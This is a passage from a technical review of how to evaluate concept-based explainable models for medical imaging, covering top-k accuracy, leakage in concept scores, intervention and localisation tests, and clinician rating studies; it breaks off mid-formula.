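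Real scores can be worse. The researchers collected patches with and without each of 200 concepts relevant to kidney tissue, then scored them with a model that compares images with text. For each concept, an average of 83 concepts in the bank distinguished the patches with it from those without it, with an AUROC of at least 0.65. For example, the model easily detected "clear cytoplasm", but "clear nucleus" also scored highly on the same patches.

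A sparse method, which describes each image with a small number of concepts, cut the average from 83 to 1.9. It was worse at detecting individual concepts, lowering the mean AUROC for the right concept from 0.731 to 0.582, but its explanations were much better. The researchers used a language model to compare explanations of seven classification tasks with descriptions approved by pathologists. The average F1 was 0.11 with the original scores, 0.31 when they kept only the 25 highest scores for each patch, and 0.47 with the sparse method. Randomly chosen concepts scored 0.09.

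The problem should be milder with 11 findings, because each is ranked against at most ten others. It could still affect "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum", whose AUROC in the XpertCausal study was only 0.73. It is also a good reason not to judge a long machine-generated list by how well the model detects each finding separately.

Similar findings can also crowd out more useful ones even when they are all correct. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of "has wings" and "flight capable", which provide almost the same information about a bird. Its method ranks concepts one at a time, scoring each candidate higher for the information it adds about the answer and lower for overlap with concepts already chosen. On a chest X-ray, this might replace "Opacities" with something more informative once "Mass" is on the list. But if the report recorded both, leaving out "Opacities"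 could lower top-k accuracy.

### How many findings to show

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured how quickly errors build up as a list of attributes gets longer. They used photographs of birds, with 312 possible attributes, and identified each bird's species from only its highest-scoring attributes. The numbers of correct and wrong attributes below are calculated from their precision figures.

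| Attributes kept | Precision | Correct | Wrong | Species identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 23% |
| 8 | 75% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 34% |
| 16 | 68% | 10.8 | 5.2 | 48% |
| 32 | 55% | 17.5 | 14.5 | 61% |
| 64 | 38% | 24.5 | 39.5 | 71% |

Going from 32 to 64 attributes added seven correct ones and 25 wrong ones. The longer list still helped the classifier, which can give an unreliable attribute a small weight, but a person would have to read all 64. On chest X-rays, additional findings become mostly wrong at a much shorter list length, because a report usually records only a few findings.

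There is little evidence on how many findings a clinician can use. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 125 people recruited online looked at everyday scenes. Those assigned to concept-based explanations marked which listed concepts were present, then guessed which of four answers a model had given.

| Concepts on the list | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer guessed correctly |
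|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

Participants with longer lists took more time and overlooked more, but they didn't get better at predicting the model's answer. Most (82%) preferred lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 32 concepts.

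That limit can't be used directly as a value of k, because participants had to check every concept on the list, including absent ones. Their 8 concepts are therefore closer to XpertCausal's full set of 11 findings than to the two it displays. Radiologists also know the terms and look for many of these findings anyway.

Panousis and Marcos found that errors in the concepts mattered more to people's trust than the length of the list. They showed 50 people the concepts that different models had used to identify birds, up to 70 at a time, and asked whether each model's answer was likely to be right. Across the models, average trust had a correlation of 0.94 with the precision of the concepts and 0.63 with how short the lists were. The second correlation was not statistically significant, but with only about eight models the study could easily have missed a real effect of length, so it does not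 show that 70 concepts are as easy to use as five.

### Cutting the list by confidence

With a fixed k, every patient's list has the same number of findings. If k = 2, the list for a normal X-ray shows "Unremarkable" and then a second finding that contradicts it, while the list for a patient with four findings leaves out at least two. The alternative is to list every finding whose probability exceeds a cut-off.

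In Panousis and Marcos's bird experiments, a cut-off of 0.5 kept about 20 attributes per image on average. Of these, 65% were correct, and the model identified 62% of the species. When the number of attributes was fixed instead, the model needed 32 per image to identify about as many species (61%), and only 55% of those attributes were correct. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 left between two and three attributes per image, of which 88% were correct, but the model then identified only 15% of the species.

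A probability cut-off is only reliable if the model's probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting the cut-off from labelled images that the model did not train on. Developers check how the model scored the right answer for each image and choose a cut-off that, say, 90% of those answers would have passed. For a new image, the model outputs every answer that passes. These will include the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new images resemble the labelled ones.

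Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, apply this to concepts and diagnoses together. For a finding that is either present or absent, the output can be "present", "absent" or both, which leaves the finding undecided. To be right about all 11 findings 90% of the time, the simplest method allows each one an error rate of only 0.9%, so it may leave many undecided. Bortolotti and colleagues also let the user set a maximum size for the output, and their method then aims for the best coverage possible within it. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead looks for the smallest set of concepts that keeps several kinds of error below limits the user chooses.

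These guarantees depend on the labels. If radiologists often leave enlarged hearts out of their reports, a method calibrated on those reports will cover what radiologists write down, not everything visible in the image.

### Whether to show absent findings

A list of present findings leaves the clinician unsure about the findings it omits. If "Pleural Disease" is missing from a list of two, the model may have predicted that it was absent or ranked it third. Absence can also be important evidence. In the earlier example, the absence of an irregular hilum lowers a patient's chance of malignancy from 10% to 3%.

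When the vocabulary is short, developers can show every concept. Bogani and colleagues limited their model to six concepts to avoid overloading participants, and displayed all six, blue for detected and grey for not detected. The model in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) bases each prediction on 14 concepts for chest X-rays and four for skin images. A doctor can reject any concept that is not present, but does not have to set a value for each one, because the researchers thought that would be too much work.

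With longer vocabularies, a reasonable compromise is to show only the absent findings that would have changed the diagnosis if present. Developers should score absent findings separately, because a model can get most of them right without using the image.

### Fixing k before the test

Developers should choose k, or the cut-off, on validation images and keep it fixed for the test. Otherwise they can pick whichever value makes their model look best. In the XpertCausal study, for example, which version scores best depends on k. Publishing the whole curve of results across values is also useful, as long as the developers named the main value in advance.

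The value of k should match the number of findings clinicians will see. XpertXAI displays two findings, so its top-2 accuracy is more relevant than its top-5 accuracy, which also counts findings that aren't displayed. If the display uses a cut-off, the developers should report recall, precision and average list length at that cut-off instead of a top-k score. In studies with clinicians, the metric should also match the display. Researchers studying melanoma have shown participants either all of a model's explanations or only the most confident one, and a single top-k score cannot describe both displays.

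## Checking that the diagnosis depends on the listed findings

Top-k accuracy doesn't take the diagnosis into account, so a model can score well while misdiagnosing patients or basing its diagnoses on something other than the findings it lists. To detect these problems, developers have to look at the findings and diagnosis together for each image, then change the findings or the image and see how the model's output changes.

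### Four combinations of findings and diagnosis

| | Right findings | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | The patient has a cancerous mass. The model lists "Mass" and diagnoses cancer. | The patient has a cancerous mass. The model lists "Enlarged Heart" and diagnoses cancer. |
| Wrong diagnosis | The patient has pneumonia. The model correctly lists "Consolidation" but diagnoses cancer. | The patient is healthy. The model mistakes the shadow of a nipple for a nodule, lists "Nodule" and diagnoses cancer. |

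A clinician can catch the error in the healthy patient by looking for the nodule and not finding it. The misdiagnosed pneumonia is harder to catch, because the clinician looks for consolidation, finds it, and may take it as support for the cancer diagnosis. A clinician may also reject a correct diagnosis because the findings listed for it are visibly wrong.

An average top-k score hides both mixed cases. The misdiagnosed pneumonia gets a full score, while the correct cancer diagnosis with the wrong finding gets zero, the same as the false alarm in the healthy patient. The 28-finding model from 2024 may have made many correct diagnoses with wrong findings, since it diagnosed nearly as well as an ordinary network despite its poor lists of findings.

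Suppose two models are each tested on 100 X-rays that have one recorded finding each. Both diagnose 80 patients correctly, and both list the right finding for 80.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right finding | 80 | 60 |
| Right diagnosis, wrong finding | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong diagnosis, right finding | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong finding | 20 | 0 |
| Top-k accuracy, all X-rays | 80% | 80% |
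| Top-k accuracy, correct diagnoses | 100% | 75% |
| Top-k accuracy, incorrect diagnoses | 0% | 100% |

Checking the listed findings protects the patient with model A, because a wrong finding always means a wrong diagnosis. With model B, every misdiagnosis comes with a correct finding, so checking the list would make a clinician more confident in the misdiagnoses.

Developers can expose the difference by reporting the score separately for correct and incorrect diagnoses. If a is the share of correct diagnoses, the overall score is

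$$S = a\,S_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,S_{\text{incorrect}}$$

The more accurate a model's diagnoses are, the less the misdiagnosed cases affect its average concept accuracy. If a model diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and its concept accuracy is 90% for those patients and 40% for the rest, its overall concept accuracy is 85%. Low concept accuracy on misdiagnosed cases suggests that the first stage misidentified the findings, while high concept accuracy suggests that the second stage produced the wrong diagnosis from the right findings.

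Developers should report the number of incorrect diagnoses next to the score calculated from them, because that number is often small. A model with 90% accuracy on 238 test images makes about 24 errors, too few for a precise score. If a model can give a patient several diagnoses, developers also need to decide in advance whether a partly correct set counts as correct.

### Findings of unequal importance

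Top-k accuracy gives every recorded finding on an image the same weight. If a report records a mass and a minor opacity, a list that includes only the opacity scores 50%, the same as a list that includes only the mass. Missing the mass lowers the image's score by 100 percentage points if the radiologist recorded nothing else, but by only 25 if there are three other findings, although the patient is no safer in the second case.

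A weighted score can correct this:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_{f\in T\cap G} w_f}{\sum_{f\in G} w_f}$$

Here T is the model's list, G is the set of recorded findings, and w_f is the importance of finding f. If the mass has a weight of 5 and the opacity has a weight of 1, a list with only the mass scores 83% and a list with only the opacity scores 17%.

The weights have to come from clinicians, and they may differ between diagnoses. Pang, Ke and colleagues asked a pathologist to look at 50 images of white blood cells and rate 11 features as having high, middle or low importance for each of five cell types (*Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*). The colour of the granules inside the cell is a key feature of eosinophils, but it doesn't help identify monocytes, which the researchers describe as having no granules. The researchers used the ratings to train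 a model, but ratings like these could also supply the weights for a score. Developers should fix the weights before testing, for the same reason they should fix k.

### How a score can carry a hidden diagnosis

Even a correct finding next to a correct diagnosis may not explain it. One reason is leakage, which occurs when the numerical score for a finding carries information that the finding's name does not. Consider two patients whose only recorded finding is "Opacities". One has cancer and the other has pneumonia, so the finding alone cannot tell them apart. A bottleneck model could still diagnose both correctly:

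| Patient | Recorded finding | Model's score for "Opacities" | Model's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Opacities | 0.70 | Cancer |
| Pneumonia | Opacities | 0.90 | Pneumonia |

The second stage has learned to output "cancer" for scores between 0.5 and 0.8 and "pneumonia" for higher scores. Training both stages together can cause this, because the first stage reduces diagnostic errors by giving the two diseases different scores. The model's top-1 accuracy and diagnostic accuracy are both 100%, but the clinician sees the same word as the reason for two different diseases.

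The code also makes corrections dangerous. If a clinician confirms that the cancer patient has opacities by setting the score to 1, the diagnosis changes from cancer to pneumonia, even though the model had already correctly predicted opacities.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. If C is the recorded value of a finding, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the diagnosis, there is leakage about the diagnosis when

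$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If every patient has opacities and half have each disease, the recorded finding reveals nothing about the diagnosis, or 0 bits. The model's score settles the question completely, which is 1 bit.

A score can also leak information about other findings. For example, the score for "Consolidation" might rise whenever there is fluid around the lung, by more than the correlation between the two recorded findings justifies. If a clinician then corrects the score for fluid, the score for consolidation still partly reflects the old value.

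Some models also openly include unnamed concepts. Wang and colleagues add "unknown concepts" to the expert findings, usually one for each possible diagnosis. These have no annotations, and their scores go directly into the final prediction. A training penalty discourages them from duplicating the named findings or each other, but two unnamed scores could still largely separate melanomas from moles. Top-k accuracy cannot detect this because it covers only the named findings.

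### Replacing scores with yes/no values

Developers can test for a code like the one in the example by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. Both patients then have a value of 1 for "Opacities", so they must get the same diagnosis, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Ideally, developers also retrain the second stage on the rounded values, since one trained on decimals may do badly just because the new inputs differ from its training data.

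A fall in accuracy after rounding shows how much the diagnosis relied on the decimals, but it doesn't prove leakage, because the decimals can carry legitimate information. A mass with a score of 0.99 is better evidence of cancer than one with a score of 0.55, and rounding turns both scores into 1.

Stable accuracy does not rule out leakage either, because a pattern of yes/no values can also identify the diagnosis. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found this problem in the bird photo dataset researchers most often use to test bottleneck models. Its usual labels give every bird of a species the same features, even if its legs or tail are out of view. These labels agree with annotators' labels for the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore recognise the species, infer its features, and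 get every label right without detecting any of those features in the photograph. A medical dataset that gave every melanoma the same findings would allow this too.

Saralajew and colleagues also tried to identify the birds using only the annotators' yes/no labels for each photograph. Their best classifier identified 37.5% of them, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but much of the gap came from features computed over the whole image. When the researchers restricted the model to small patches, the accuracy of a separate classifier using the model's scores fell from 72% to 43%.

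Medical developers can make the same comparison by training a classifier on the recorded findings alone. If the full model diagnoses much better than that classifier, it is probably using information missing from its list.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of findings are usually incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will miss diagnoses that the image could support. In the paper's main example, the models had only 22 of the 112 bird features. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of species, while a model with 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3%. The two predicted the named features almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

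The paper calls leakage benign if the additional values supply the information that the list lacks and the information from each named finding stays in the part of the model that a user changes when correcting that finding. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga trains the model to predict well after all the named findings are set to their true values. Unlike some leaky models, the model trained this way became more accurate as users supplied more true values.

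With the special training, the leaky model also seemed to use the named features in much the same way as the strict model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the special training, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the strict one.

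This is good evidence that an unnamed channel doesn't have to displace the named features, but it doesn't show that the named features account for the diagnosis. Hundreds of unnamed values with small weights can have a large combined effect even if none reaches the top five. The additional 25.7 percentage points of accuracy must have come from something other than the 22 features.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that an incomplete list limits strict models too. Most patients would probably prefer the more accurate model. But a strict model's list accounts for its diagnosis, while a clinician cannot tell how much of a leaky model's diagnosis its list accounts for. Developers who allow leakage should therefore report how well the model diagnoses from the named findings alone, and ideally show how much other information contributed to each patient's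 diagnosis.

### Correcting the findings

An intervention test replaces predicted findings with the recorded ones and measures whether the diagnosis improves. In August 2026, Ma and Gilhuijs ran this test on models trained on findings labelled for only 10% of patients. They corrected every finding the models had got wrong and left the second stage unchanged.

| Images | AUC with predicted findings | AUC with corrected findings | Gain | AUC for the findings themselves |
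|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 | 0.741 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 | 0.787 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 | 0.642 |

All three gains suggest that the second stage uses the findings sensibly. Their sizes are harder to interpret, because a gain depends both on how many findings were wrong and on how much the diagnosis relies on them. The model predicted findings least well for lung nodules, so there was more to correct. A large gain was also more likely for nodules because both the findings and the "malignant" label came from radiologists' ratings of the same nodules. The small gain for breast masses is more worrying, because correcting the findings hardly helped even though the model's predictions of them were far from perfect. The diagnosis may therefore depend only weakly on what the findings' names mean.

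Ma and Gilhuijs call this an oracle test because it assumes that someone knows which findings are wrong. A clinician has to find the errors first, and may introduce new ones. In a more realistic but very small test by Huy and colleagues, a medical student raised a tuberculosis model's F1 from 94.4% to 95.1% by rejecting findings.

Correcting only some of the findings can make the diagnosis worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues tested this in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (October 2026). Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored the paper, which follows up the earlier case for benign leakage. The researchers trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 features, each with an extra unnamed channel, and corrected the features one at a time in 512 random orders.

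With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the average error was slightly lower after all 50 corrections than at the start, but in 91.2% of the correction orders it rose above its starting level at some point. These rises were small, peaking at 0.0054 on average, compared with an increase of 0.0198 after full correction in models trained without this method. Verghese and colleagues then added a training penalty for any correction that increased the error. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful step to 51.4% and the average peak to 0.0004, with almost no loss of accuracy.

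Correcting a finding can make the diagnosis worse because the second stage has adapted to the first stage's mistakes. Suppose a model often scores masses near the heart too low, and its unnamed channel compensates by raising the probability of cancer for those patients. If a clinician corrects the mass score, the compensation remains, so the model overestimates the risk. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet one of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions exactly and the other arbitrarily closely, and still become arbitrarily worse after a correction.

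Their experiments used models with an unnamed channel, but they point out that a strict bottleneck can have a similar problem. Correcting one of two related findings may create a combination that was absent from the second stage's training data. Clinicians will usually correct only a few findings, so developers should publish the diagnostic accuracy after one, two and three corrections as well as after full correction.

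A diagnosis that improves after the concept scores are corrected also doesn't show how the model reached its original diagnosis. Setting a score to exactly 0 or 1 erases any hidden information in it, so the test measures how the second stage handles clean inputs. It may handle the first stage's own scores differently.

### Removing a finding

Another test is to remove a finding and measure how much the diagnosis changes. Pang and colleagues set the values for one feature to zero and record the change in the probability of each cell type. In their illustration, removing granule colour lowers the probability of an eosinophil from 90% to 50%, while removing cell shape lowers it only to 89%. This model therefore relies on granule colour, as a pathologist would.

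Using zero for an unknown finding can mislead, because in many models zero means "absent". In the invented example for XpertCausal, a patient with an irregular hilum had a 61% chance of malignancy. That chance returns to the 10% that applies to all patients if the model ignores the hilum, but falls to 3% if the model treats the hilum as normal. Developers should choose the version that matches their question and report which one they used.

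Wang and colleagues set every score above a threshold to zero and lowered the threshold in steps. At low thresholds the AUC for diagnosis fell to about 50%, no better than chance, which they took as confirmation that the explanations were faithful. But any bottleneck model would fall to chance if all its scores were set to zero, because its second stage would receive the same input for every patient. The model in the opacities example would too, even though its score contains a hidden code. The test shows that the diagnosis depends on the scores, but not that each score measures the finding it is named after.

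A more informative version of this test removes only the k findings that the clinician sees and compares the effect with that of removing k others. If removing the others changes the diagnosis just as much, the list does not show which findings mattered for that patient.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, provide an extreme example of numbers that determine the output but have lost their meaning. Their model estimates ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. It first predicts the chamber's volume when full and after contraction, and then calculates

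$$\text{ejection fraction} = 100 \times \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{contracted}}}{V_{\text{full}}}$$

The model calculates the ejection fraction only from the two chamber volumes it predicts from the video. Wrong volumes can still give the right ejection fraction, since 1.8 and 0.9 millilitres give 50%, just as 120 and 60 do. When the researchers trained the model on the ejection fraction alone, its predictions for the volume of the full chamber all lay between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres, while the true average was 91.6. Its average error for the ejection fraction was still only 6.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for a model that skipped the volumes.

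This model would pass a removal test, because removing either volume would ruin its answer. But if a cardiologist corrected only the full chamber's volume, from 1.8 to 120 millilitres, the ejection fraction would jump from 50% to 99%. Training the model on the measured volumes as well reduced its average error for the full chamber from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres, but increased its error for the ejection fraction by 0.4 points. Bottleneck models that learn from labelled findings are partly protected from this problem, because the labels tie each score to the finding it is named after.

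### Checking where the evidence is

A score can match the recorded finding and still come from the wrong part of the image. On a chest X-ray, a model might infer fluid around the lung from an enlarged heart, because heart failure often causes both. It would be right about most patients but wrong about those with only one of the two conditions. Developers can check for this by measuring the model's accuracy on those patients separately.

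Researchers can also compare the regions a model responds to with regions that clinicians have marked. In the pointing game, the model scores a hit if the point with the strongest response lies inside the marked region. Huy and colleagues used this test on chest X-rays of patients with tuberculosis. Their own model compares patches of the X-ray with stored examples of each finding, and a doctor can delete examples that show something irrelevant.

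| Model | Pointing-game hits | F1 for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, which uses unnamed image patches | 19.5% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 55.1% | 88.6% |
| Similarity-reasoning model | 60.9% | 94.4% |
| Same model after a doctor deleted bad examples | 79.5% | 94.0% |

PIP-Net diagnosed as well as the final model but pointed to the right place only a quarter as often, so accurate diagnosis does not guarantee good evidence. After the doctor's review removed just 14 of the 1,400 stored examples, hits rose by 18.6 points and F1 fell by 0.4. Huy and colleagues take this as a hint that some of the original model's accuracy came from shortcuts. The fall in F1 is too small to support that conclusion alone, but the rise in hits shows that a few bad examples had often determined where the model pointed.

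A model's accuracy on the findings can be just as uninformative about where in the image its evidence comes from. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026) trained one model in the ordinary way and another with a penalty for using evidence from outside the relevant area. This area was the lump for findings about its shape, margin and brightness, and a band of tissue underneath for shadowing and brightening behind it.

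| | Ordinary bottleneck | With location training |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest evidence inside the lump | 21.1% | 91.5% |
| Strongest evidence inside the band underneath | 9.1% | 66.1% |
| AUROC for findings | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| AUROC for diagnosis | 0.869 | 0.892 |

The ordinary model's strongest evidence for a lump's features usually came from outside the lump, yet its AUROC for the findings was only 0.03 lower. A top-k score would probably not have revealed the problem either.

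The 91.5% hit rate is partly due to the researchers training the model to do well on this test. The test is also coarse, because it uses the same area for shape, margin and brightness, so a model could confuse them and still score a hit. A good location score doesn't guarantee an equally good diagnosis either. When Tonmoy and colleagues trained with slightly shrunken outlines of the lumps, the hit rate stayed about the same, at 93.5%, but the AUROC for diagnosis fell to 0.853, a larger change than the usual variation between test runs. Hit rates also need to be compared with chance, since a random point would hit a region that covers 20% of the image 20% of the time.

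A map of the model's responses can mislead, because each point on it may depend on pixels from much of the image. A more direct test is to cover the relevant region and check whether the score for the finding falls. Saralajew and colleagues did this with images of birds and found that the scores of one popular type of model barely changed when they covered the relevant body part. Restricting a model to small patches of the image made its evidence easier to locate, but with the usual species-wide labels, the model still used the head to predict features of the wing and tail.

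*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to photographs of the retina. It alters regions of the image, measures how the scores for findings such as lesions and blood vessels change, and fits a simpler model to those changes. For findings from an image-segmentation model, the simpler model explained about 85% of the variation in the scores. That makes its account of which regions matter reasonably credible, but a clinician still has to judge whether they are the right regions. The segmentation model was better at locating its evidence, while a model that combines images and language did better on the faithfulness test for blood vessels, a difference that a single reliability score would have hidden.

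Developers can also alter a finding and see where the image changes. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to strengthen or weaken a finding, then highlights the pixels that changed. Its model's average F1 for findings was 63% on skin images and 39% on chest X-rays, where an ordinary bottleneck model also reached 39%. The paper shows the highlighted locations only in example pictures, although its skin dataset includes regions marked by dermatologists that could have been used to calculate a hit rate. Strengthening one finding can also alter others that usually accompany it, which the method tries to limit by keeping only the pixels that change consistently across different strengths.

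### A shortcut that can pass all of these tests

In the earlier example, the model detects pneumothorax from the chest drain but labels its evidence "absent lung markings". Correcting that finding improves the diagnosis, and removing it makes the diagnosis worse. Rounding the score to yes or no changes little, because the drain is either there or not. The drain often lies in the same part of the chest as the trapped air, so the model can score a hit in the pointing game. Covering that region hides both the drain and the air.

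To expose this shortcut, developers have to test the model on images in which the drain and the disease don't appear together. They can use images of patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who have no drain, and of patients whose lung has expanded again but who still have one. They could also digitally erase the drain and leave the rest of the image unchanged. All of these tests require someone to suspect first that the model relies on the drain.

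Images from other hospitals or devices can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. Pang and colleagues' bottleneck models had an F1 above 99% on white blood cells from their training dataset. On two datasets with different stains and equipment, the F1 of one model fell to 66.3% and 54.5%. Training it to rely on the features that the pathologist considered important raised these figures to 70.5% and 58.4%, while training with randomly chosen priorities gave 67.4% and 52.7%. The confidence intervals were wide, so the benefit is uncertain, but the original model's fall of more than 30 points is clear. The fall could come from shortcuts or from features that look different under another stain. To tell which, developers would need to score the features separately on the new images.

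## Asking clinicians to rate the explanations

After scoring a model's findings against the recorded ones, developers often ask a clinician to rate the explanations. A clinician can accept a synonym that software would count as wrong, and can object to a false finding that top-k accuracy ignores. But the rating depends on the clinician's opinion. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey that found 179 radiology studies with AI explanations from 2016 to early 2021, only one of which used a formal measure of the quality of its explanations.

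### The XpertXAI rating study

In 2025, Rafferty and colleagues asked a radiologist with more than ten years' experience to rate explanations for 60 chest X-rays, 40 cancerous and 20 healthy. For each X-ray, the radiologist scored the clinical relevance of the explanation from each of six methods as fully irrelevant (0), mostly irrelevant (1), mostly relevant (2) or fully relevant (3).

| Method | Explanation | Cancerous X-rays | Healthy X-rays |
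|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM | Heatmap | Mostly 0 | Mostly 0 |
| CXR-LLaVA | Written report | Often low | Fairly good |
| XCBs | Five concepts | Often 2 or 3 | Lower, with invented findings |
| XpertXAI | Two findings | Mostly 3 | All 3 |

On one X-ray with a hilar mass, LIME and Grad-CAM scored 0 and SHAP scored 1. CXR-LLaVA also scored 0, because its report missed the mass and suggested a pneumothorax. XCBs found the mass but added a consolidation that wasn't there, and scored 2. XpertXAI listed "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum".

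The radiologist's only criticism of XpertXAI was that it sometimes labelled a mass as a nodule, or the reverse. Radiologists distinguish the two by size, so this is a fairly mild error. It would count as a complete miss under top-k accuracy, but a rater can give partial credit.

The heatmaps often highlighted clear areas of lung or areas outside the lungs. Rafferty and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with regions that radiologists had outlined on 921 other X-rays, and the heatmaps often missed those regions. So the low scores on cancerous X-rays probably don't just reflect one radiologist's taste. The healthy X-rays were a less fair test because they had no abnormality to highlight.

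Clinicians don't always dislike heatmaps. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which two dermatologists compared five heatmap methods for melanoma and preferred Grad-CAM and a variant of it. They compared only heatmaps, so their preference doesn't show that they would have rated Grad-CAM highly next to a list of findings.

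XpertXAI's perfect score on healthy X-rays is puzzling. XpertXAI displays two findings, and only "Unremarkable" describes a healthy scan, so the second should have been a sign of disease. The radiologist either saw only "Unremarkable" or ignored the second finding, and the paper doesn't explain which.

### What the ratings add to the concept scores

XpertXAI came first in both the ratings and the concept scores, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. A radiologist chose XpertXAI's findings, radiologists wrote the reports used to score them, and a radiologist rated the results. All of this favours a model that uses a radiologist's vocabulary. A model that relied on chest drains to make its predictions but displayed textbook findings could do well on both measures.

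Because the radiologist looked at the X-rays, the ratings suggest that the concept scores were not just a product of matching phrases. The ratings also show that XCBs and CXR-LLaVA had opposite weaknesses, which an average over all X-rays would hide.

Rafferty and colleagues don't say whether the rater had also chosen and grouped XpertXAI's findings. They use the phrase "our expert radiologist" for both roles, which suggests one person did both. If so, the rater was judging a model built on their own view of which findings matter.

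The paper doesn't mention masking (hiding from the radiologist which method produced each explanation). Even with the names removed, the radiologist could have recognised XpertXAI by its two findings and XCBs by its five concepts with plus and minus signs. Showing two findings from each method, without the signs, would have made the comparison fairer.

The study had only one rater and a small sample. Even a perfect result on 20 healthy X-rays has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 84%. Rafferty and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was limited and attribute its size to the radiologist's availability.

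### Other rating studies

In *NV-Reason-CT*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists to assess a model that writes both a CT report and an account of its reasoning. The radiologists read ten scans, eight of them abnormal, first without the model and then, after a short distraction, with its output. They rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

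| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The reasoning includes correct statements about key observations | 4.75 |
| The reasoning contains no speculative or unsupported statements | 4.75 |
| The AI identified a relevant finding I initially missed | 2.60 |
| The AI's suggestions improved my final decision | 4.70 |
| The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions | 4.95 |

Asking separate questions made these results more informative than a single relevance score would have been. The radiologists thought the model was accurate but seldom learned anything new from it. They said they had missed nothing in their first reading, yet agreed in every case that the model had improved their final decision. Perhaps it made them more confident or helped them word the report. The study didn't measure whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

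The radiologists could not know whether the statement about bias was true, since people who have been misled usually don't realise it. The average reported time for reading and reporting a scan fell from 26 minutes to 13, but the second reading was always of a scan the radiologists had just seen. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the results as preliminary perceptions.

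Harmanani and colleagues asked a breast radiologist to rate 20 randomly chosen explanations without knowing the true diagnoses. The three-part rubric covered how coherent and clinically valid the explanations were. Hiding the diagnoses is sensible because a rater who knows the model was wrong may mark down its explanation for that reason alone.

But their model also shows that ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness. It predicts the diagnosis from the image without using its predicted findings. A language model then receives the diagnosis, the findings and part of the BI-RADS guideline, and writes a step-by-step justification. It may write a good argument even for a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist can judge whether the argument is sound, but not whether the findings influenced the diagnosis.

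*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, but it used everyday photographs instead of medical images. Participants, mostly students, compared two concept-based explanations of the same photograph and either chose the better one or called them equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of 900 pairs. With both kinds of tie counted as one answer, all three agreed on only 31.4% of pairs, compared with the 11% expected if they had chosen at random among the three answers. On another 12.1% of pairs, all three gave different answers. Radiologists might agree more often about X-rays, but a study with one rater can't show whether they do.

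### Whether plausibility should count as quality

These ratings largely measure plausibility. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that researchers should not use plausibility to judge or improve explanation methods. They cite a review of papers that proposed new methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

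Their main objection concerns plausible explanations for wrong diagnoses, which they call misleading explanations. If a method makes every explanation more convincing, clinicians will accept more of the model's correct diagnoses and more of its wrong ones. Suppose a clinician either accepts the model's diagnosis or ignores it and decides alone. If the clinician is equally accurate on every kind of case, the accuracy of the two together is

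$$A_{\text{team}} = a\,t + h\,[1 - a\,t - (1-a)\,f]$$

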